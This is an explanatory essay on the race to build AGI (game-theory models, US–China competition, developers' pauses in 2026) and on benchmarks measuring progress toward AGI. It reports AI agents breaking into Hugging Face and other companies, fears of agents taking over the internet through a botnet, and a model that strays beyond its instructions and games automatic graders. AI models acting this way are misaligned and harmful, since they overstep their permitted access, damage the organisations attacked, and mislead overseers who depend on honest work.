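Some invented numbers show how finely balanced the decision can be. Suppose that without the careful developer, there is a 20% chance that AGI leads to catastrophe. If the careful developer joins, it has a 30% chance of leading, and its system would carry a 10% risk. Otherwise a rival leads, and because the extra competition has made the rival hurry, its system carries a 25% risk. The total is:

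0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 25% = 3% + 17.5% = 20.5%

Joining has made the world slightly more dangerous. If competition raises the rival's risk only to 22%, the total risk is 18.4%, and joining helps. Joining helps as long as the rival's risk stays below about 24.3%. Other changes can also affect whether joining helps.

| Assumptions | Total risk if the careful developer joins | Compared with 20% if it stays out |
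|---|---|---|
| Rival's risk rises to 25% | 20.5% | Worse |
| Rival's risk rises to 22% | 18.4% | Better |
| Rival's risk is 25%, but the careful developer has a 40% chance of leading | 19% | Better |
| Rival would be at 25%, but uses the careful developer's published research and cuts its risk by a tenth | 18.75% | Better |
| Rival's risk is 22%, but the careful developer's own risk is really 18% | 20.8% | Worse |

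Nobody knows the true values. The people estimating them have usually founded or joined a company because they believe it is careful, so they are unlikely to put its risk at 18%.

The calculation also gives a careful developer a reason to speed up, since a better chance of leading lowers the total risk. But speeding up may make its rivals hurry more. Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to raise the industry's standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

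### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, used game theory to work out how much safety competing teams would give up. Their model has these parts:

- **Teams:** n teams compete to build the first powerful AI.
- **Capability:** each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu). When μ is large, differences in skill matter more than cutting corners.
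- **Safety:** each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Winner:** the team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
- **Outcome:** the winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- **Enmity:** success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, so at e = 1 a team considers it as bad as a disaster.

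Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's victory. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n)

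If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. These examples show the risk when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

A third team therefore raises the risk from 50% to 67%, even though it is no more reckless than the other two. It could bring the risk back to 50% either by lowering enmity among all the teams from 1 to two thirds, or by inventing precautions that slow every team down by a third less, which has the same effect as raising μ from 1 to 1.5. In this model, a careful newcomer does good by changing how its rivals behave, so it has to share what it learns about safety.

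Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two fiercely opposed teams and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, because a weak team then knows that it can win only by taking risks. If all the capabilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. AI developers publish test scores with most of their new models, so they know a good deal about their rivals' capabilities.

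The model may be harsher than reality because it assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, no government intervenes, the teams cannot make agreements, and precautions always slow a team down. Amodei disputes the last assumption. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If safety attracts staff and customers, a careful company does not have to fall behind.

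Other assumptions may be too optimistic. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also points to a problem with relying on fear to make people careful. In the paper, a misaligned AGI harms every competitor, whoever built it. A developer that expects to suffer the same catastrophe if its rival wins gains no protection by letting the rival go first, so the shared danger, however large, does not affect its decision.

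### The United States and China

Governments use much the same argument about each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race:

1. AGI is technically possible soon.
2. Whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that power.
4. Another country is racing, or soon will be.

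In the United States, officials and companies have made this case since at least 2024, when a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Zuckerberg's support for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

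Anthropic writes that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI because whoever leads can shape the rules. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at the company, told a Senate committee that chips were the most important factor the United States could control. He said access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Restricting chip exports also holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but Anthropic has given up some business by refusing to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

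Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory, to show why racing can seem unavoidable. Here, the players are the two countries. Higher numbers are better, and only their ranking matters.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 3 each | US 0, China 4 |
| **The US races** | US 4, China 0 | 2 each |

The United States does better by racing, whether or not China races. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing instead of 3, and if China races, it gets 2 instead of 0. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

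Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because haste would make several disasters more likely, some of which would harm the winner too. A country might lose control of its AGI, or its rival might start a war to stop it from building one. Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of racing together from 2 to 1. A country that expects the other to hold back should then hold back as well, since it gets 3 instead of 2. One that expects the other to race should still race, since it gets 1 instead of 0. The outcome now depends on whether the countries trust each other to hold back. Inspections and agreements can build that trust, though talk of victory can destroy it.

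Much therefore depends on what China is doing. Its government has emphasised spreading AI through the economy more than reaching AGI, notably in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

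Chinese developers are more ambitious, and several have named AGI as their goal. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told the Chinese publication Waves in 2024 that Chinese AI could not follow forever, and that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. This supports Chhabra's view that the controls matter. A government can decline to race while its companies try hard to catch up. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in calling for cooperation, so China's statements do not show what it would do if it caught up.

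The Manhattan Project, which both Altman and the US commission took as a model, is a warning against assuming that a rival is racing, because a project can easily continue after the threat that justified it has gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined it because he feared a German atomic bomb. He left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its attempt, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

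The United States and China began to discuss AI more formally in September 2026, around a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds.

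Amodei welcomed the channel but wants the United States to keep its export controls. In China, this combination looks more like containment than caution. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi called Amodei's proposal to slow down a "Cold War playbook", and quotes a similar attack from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

### What the developers did in 2026

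The developers' conduct in 2026 is a better test of the safety argument than their essays, because some of their decisions were costly.

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards |
| August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August |
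| August | Anthropic | Said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Promised outside evaluators access like that of employees; OpenAI soon made the same promise |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
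| 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed training its next model and proposed principles for legislation |

In February, Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. This follows directly from the argument for joining the race, since a careful company that stops when it is level with the others leaves the lead to a less careful one. But it also means the promise to stop no longer applies when competition is fiercest. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap instead, with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

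The summer's accidents make it harder to argue that who builds AI determines how safe it is. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. The developers differed more in how they reported the accidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

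In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed placing evaluators inside each company, having democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and trying to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

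Amodei also explained why a pause made little sense to him in 2023. The models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying them for dangerous behaviour was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That weakens one reason for building more capable models quickly. If safety researchers already have plenty to study, they can make progress for a year or two without a better model, and Amodei wants to use the time that way.

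Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support for his proposal, according to Alberto, while Trump rejected a slowdown. The accord that Trump and the six companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that violated it would risk little more than its reputation.

On 30 November, Anthropic decided to move pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, from November to January, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress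 by January.

The delay is a competitive setback for Anthropic. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could use up nearly half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the setback "very substantial". But Anthropic can keep selling its existing models while it waits, and 11 days earlier it had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market launch on record. American models are also generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up less than a quarter of that lead. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason to refuse a short pause, though it could be a reason to refuse a long one.

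Amodei also asked for laws that would bind his competitors. They would require risk assessments, independent tests and evaluators inside each company, and would limit both recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of progress. Regulators could block a model's release or even its training. In passages thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. Doctorow's suspicion that calls for such laws serve the large developers applies here too, but these two positions count against it. OpenAI proposed its own limits on superintelligence the same month.

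### Does the argument create the race it fears?

People worried about AI have founded several of its leading developers. Shane Legg of DeepMind said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they feared that Google and DeepMind would build AGI first. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Each founder could argue that somebody else would build AGI anyway, and each new company made that more likely.

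thezvi makes the same objection to Anthropic today. By racing to superintelligence in order to set an example, he argues, Anthropic encourages others to copy its pace as well as its safety practices, and he considers even its best practices badly inadequate. In January, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as a commitment to race on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

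One reply is that the race would have happened without OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta had the money, researchers and computers to build large language models, and Chinese developers wanted to build them too. Someone would very likely have attempted AGI even if Altman had never written to Musk. But this isn't enough to justify joining the race, because timing matters too. If the two companies brought powerful AI forward by several years, they left others that much less time to prepare for it.

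The better reply is that careful developers can influence their rivals in ways outsiders cannot. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause did not produce one. When Amodei promised to let evaluators into Anthropic, Altman quickly made the same promise for OpenAI. That is some evidence for a race to the top, but promises are easy to make, and thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

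Zuckerberg has a more personal doubt about people who build what they fear. Alarm can be good publicity, and we might expect someone who truly foresaw a catastrophe to stay away. But people do handle dangerous things to protect others from them. Virologists sometimes make a virus more infectious to learn how it might evolve. Critics object that an accident could cause the outbreak the work is meant to prevent, and Anthropic's critics make much the same objection. The virologists can be sincere and still be wrong about the risk. A lack of fear doesn't make a developer safe either, since Meta's own model hacked another company in 2026.

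A better test of the argument is what its supporters would do if nobody else were racing. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Someone who builds AGI only because others will should say yes. Amodei has not answered this directly, but he gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first depends on rivals. It can explain why he wants Anthropic to be among the leaders, but he would still have the other two reasons to want powerful AI if everyone else stopped.

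## How close are present systems to the target?

By December 2026, AI systems had met the loosest definitions of AGI, but nobody had shown that any system met the strictest ones. The best models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Each definition of AGI calls for different evidence. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests Chollet devised, gives another definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: AGI is the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

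| Definition of AGI | Evidence that would meet it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas) | Useful attempts at almost any request in words | Met |
| Median human at most mental tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Scores at or above the median of a representative sample of adults | Not shown; lasting memory is the clearest gap |
| Median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks (Morris and colleagues, Level 2) | Comparisons with practitioners across most kinds of mental work | Met for many short, well-specified tasks |
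| Any skill, learned as efficiently as people learn it (ARC Prize) | Nobody can find tasks that people pick up easily and AI cannot | One hard test passed, under favourable conditions |
| Better than people at most valuable work, with high autonomy (OpenAI's Charter) | Finished jobs that employers accept, with little supervision | Not shown |
| Every cognitive capability of the brain (Hassabis) | An original theory worked out from old evidence, as in his Einstein test | Not shown |

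### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games. Players, human or machine, get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal by trying moves. The games require almost no outside knowledge, so a model gains little from its training on internet text. People can solve every game, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes trials with 458 people.

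The score depends on efficiency as well as success. Under the rules published with the test in March 2026, ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the system used, then squares the result. A system that finishes a level in 40 actions when the baseline is 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 200 actions gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a system solved the games but used many more actions than the baseline.

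In March the best model scored under 1%. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes back its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

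| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Provider Adapter harness: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the harnesses' scores differ by 36 to 60 points. More effort helps a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the other. More reasoning on each move seems to make up for some of the information the model has lost. It also lowers the cost, because a model that wins in fewer moves makes fewer requests.

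OpenAI had pressed for the fuller harness since July. It wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the low scores of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had puzzled it, since the model could solve open problems in mathematics and finish a Pokémon game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one ARC game, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

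The Standard score is better for comparing developers, because every model gets the same treatment. The higher score is a fairer measure of whether Astra can learn a new game, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from both harnesses. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and it worked out a game's rules as logical statements in its own shorthand.

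Neither harness tests whether the learning lasts. The model's network does not change during play, so the model keeps what it has learned only as long as the surrounding software preserves the record. The games are also small and respond at once to every move, whereas someone learning to manage a building site gets slower and more confusing feedback.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses tasks that are closer to paid work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert needs. The model itself may finish much faster. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation:

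1. People do each task in a large set of mostly software tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon works the same way.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

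Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more for 50% success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives about four hours for 80%. If the first figure were exactly 16 hours, b would be 1, and the curve would predict these results:

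| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

A "16-hour" model fails half the time at 16-hour tasks. An employer who can tolerate one failure in a hundred could leave it unsupervised only on tasks of up to ten minutes. The 50% figure is more useful when the work is quick to check, as with a program that can be tested, because the user can discard the failures and try again.

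METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its task set at the time had too few longer tasks to show where a model that solved nearly the whole set would start to fail. The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, for example from 16 hours to 11, but could not rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60%. The choice of tasks can matter as much. Excluding the public tasks, which made up about 15% of the set, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. However, when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks in January, most results stayed within the earlier margins of error.

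In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that call for judgement. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaker results probably come from training, since a computer can't check the answer to either task.

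### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Developers have begun to publish how often their agents finish ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents' success depends on the kind of work at least as much as on its length. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

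These results look much weaker than METR's. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of OpenAI's two ranges and fit a curve like METR's, the success rate is 50% on tasks of a little over two hours and 80% on tasks of about 16 minutes. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, but Naam, a technology writer, used more of OpenAI's data and also got 16 minutes after adjusting for vague or impossible tasks. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. Extrapolating from METR's scale would have given about nine hours for OpenAI's best models, 33 times as long as Naam found.

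Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using skilled testers who are new to the particular problem. A specialist working on familiar code might be up to ten times faster, so an hour of work at OpenAI could correspond to as many as ten of METR's hours. That still leaves a factor of about three unexplained. Naam attributes it to the messiness of ordinary work, which automatically graded tests tend to leave out.

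But success rates at work can also understate how much a model has improved, because researchers give better agents harder jobs, and the failures on those jobs hold the average down. OpenAI's researchers value their coding agents' help. When they were asked what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, their median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

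Outsiders have trouble checking such figures. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its records, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect secrets that might help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check how it reached them.

### Paid work and household errands

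Two tests from 2025 directly measure performance on the kind of paid work that OpenAI's Charter describes. For one of them, the OpenAI paper *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from people in 44 occupations. The tasks include preparing a legal brief, a nursing plan or a spreadsheet for a sales manager. A model gets the instructions and files and returns a finished piece of work. Experts in the occupation then compare it with a human professional's version without knowing which is which. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons.

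*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI systems on 240 complete freelance projects, including product videos, architectural plans and computer games. Freelancers had spent an average of about 29 hours on each project. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as readily as the freelancer's. The best system in October 2025 passed on 2.5% of the projects.

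The 70.9% score on GDPval and the 2.5% score on freelance projects are only two months apart, so most of the difference must come from the tests. GDPval tasks have clear instructions, mostly produce documents, and are completed in one round. A freelance project may require several programs, hours of consistent work and the ability to judge whether a video looks right, and a single broken file can make it fail. Both results predate every 2026 model, so they don't measure how much paid work current systems can do, but they show that scores on well-specified tasks can be far higher than scores on whole jobs.

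OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a newer measure of office skills. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes.

If the target is defined by what the median adult can do, everyday errands matter as much as professional work. OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people on what they wanted an assistant to do, and about 100 users then wrote tasks and marking schemes. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2. Astra scored 93.1% at finding the right kindergarten after a move and 90.4% at planning meals for a parent newly diagnosed with diabetes. OpenAI designed this test and ran it on its own models, so independent results would be stronger evidence. Calling any of these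 scores human-level would also require a human score on the same tasks.

### Ten abilities, scored separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts mental ability into broad groups based on a century of human test results. It scores an AI system on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

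| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, everyday facts | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule in a new puzzle | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of events in a video | 2 | 4 |
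| Long-term memory storage | Remembering last week's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Following speech, rhythm and tone | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The separate scores are more informative than the total. A model could get full marks on everything except long-term memory storage and still score 90 in total, but it would forget each day's work by the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. They also warn that developers can hide a weakness with a substitute, such as giving a model a very long text so that it appears to remember. The equal weights are a choice, and a theory of how abilities vary among people may fit machines badly. People who are good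 at mathematics usually have a good working memory too, but machines may not follow that pattern.

GPT-5 is also well behind current models. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that on-the-spot reasoning has improved greatly since GPT-5. Products now keep notes about their users, which helps with memory, but looking up a note is different from getting better at a job through practice.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a test that reports results for ten faculties separately and gives no total. But the test is still a plan, and several of the faculties don't yet have good tests. When Google DeepMind announced the plan in March 2026, it also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, attention, social cognition, planning and self-control, and awareness of one's own thinking. Until researchers have such tests, and human results to compare with a model's, nobody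 can say whether a model meets the company's own definition.

### Perplexity

All of these tests wear out as models improve. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that should last longer. Before a model learns to hold a conversation or solve problems, it spends most of its training learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. The usual form is the logarithm:

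log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score 0. The first two columns below come from OpenAI, and the others follow from them if the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The last column is a geometric mean.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the right token |
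|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% |
| Where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

A perplexity of 2.69 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.69 equally likely tokens. The model behind OpenAI's mathematical results had a log perplexity of about 0.76, which is 0.15 lower than GPT-4's. This difference multiplies across tokens, so over a passage of 100 tokens the model would give the correct text about 3.3 million times the probability that GPT-4 gives it. Predicting a line of code that well often requires working out what the programmer was trying to do, which is why Pachocki treats prediction as a sign of intelligence.

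The figures come from OpenAI's private code, so they measure how well models predict computer programs rather than language in general. Pachocki concedes several other limits. Developers use different training and test data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also does not capture improvements from later stages of training, including the step-by-step reasoning that made models much better at mathematics. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if that minimum were 0.6, but only a seventh if it were 0.2.

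The third limit is the most serious for judging how close AGI is. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-5, released between the two, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-ability test, so a model can come much closer to human abilities without predicting text much better. Mowshowitz also reports two reasons to doubt the data. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

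The scale also has no point that marks human-level general ability. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token in ordinary web text and found them worse at it than even small language models of the time. If matching people at prediction were enough for AGI, AGI would have arrived before ChatGPT. OpenAI can use perplexity to tell that its models are improving, and when, but not how much improvement is still needed, because Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear at 0.70.

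### The case that AGI has arrived

In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued that existing language models already counted as AGI. Earlier AI programs each did the job they were built for, while language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians recognise as a general-purpose electronic computer although any modern phone outperforms it. On this view, later models are better AGIs, and people who withhold the term until a system is perfect confuse how general it is with how well it performs.

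Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting words should lead to general ability, because predicting the next word of a physics lecture or a quarrel takes knowledge of physics or of people. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it has what it needs for the other tasks. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, since patients who lose their speech to brain damage can still play chess. He thinks language models have no such division, and they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

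Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, argued that AI already has human-level intelligence in a February 2026 comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They argued that people credit each other with general intelligence from behaviour alone, across many subjects, and that machines deserve the same standard. They added that gaps in ability alone can't disqualify a machine, because no individual excels at everything. They also cited a 2025 Turing test in which judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

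OpenAI's claim is newer and more cautious. Musser reports that the company said AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with the release of Astra in September. OpenAI could point to a single model's strong results in mathematics, programming, computer use and unfamiliar games, whereas earlier systems such as AlphaFold each did one thing.

### The case that it has not

ARC Prize wrote in April 2026 that "We do not yet have AGI", because people could still learn things that AI could not. Astra has since passed the test behind that statement, but ARC Prize has not declared AGI. Its position is consistent, because it builds each test to find the remaining gap between people and machines and expects to build a harder one when models pass. Its claim that AGI has not arrived would become unreasonable only if its researchers kept looking for tasks that ordinary people learn easily and models do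 not, and could no longer find any.

Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who revived the idea of AGI, objects to how much data current systems need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and still reason much better. Today's models are trained on a large part of the internet. Their need for data is a practical problem where data is scarce, as with a rare disease or a new employer's way of doing things. It is a weaker objection to calling them AGI, since most definitions concern what a system can do, not how much data it was trained on.

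In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI. He has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases like those in their training data but fail unpredictably on others, because they lack explicit models of how the world works. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 only partly supports his view. Astra turned unfamiliar games into symbolic rules, much as Marcus had said a capable system would have to, but he had doubted that language models could do this. He also co-wrote the ten-ability definition, so he has accepted a test that a machine could pass.

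Hassabis has said that current systems lack continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. A new employee usually makes fewer mistakes by the third month than in the first week. A model that has finished training does not improve through experience in the same way. It can use information from an earlier session only if a program saves that information and includes it in the model's input.

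GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, illustrates the complaint about consistency. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but often cannot work out what its user wants. He adds that it tends to stray beyond its instructions and to produce work that would score well with an automatic grader. Most of the users whose reactions he collected disliked it. Altman called the model's intelligence extraordinary but accepted that OpenAI had more to do to make its models good to work with. Measured abilities also vary between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the first Astra a record 170 in mathematics, above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but 164 in programming, below Fable's 167.

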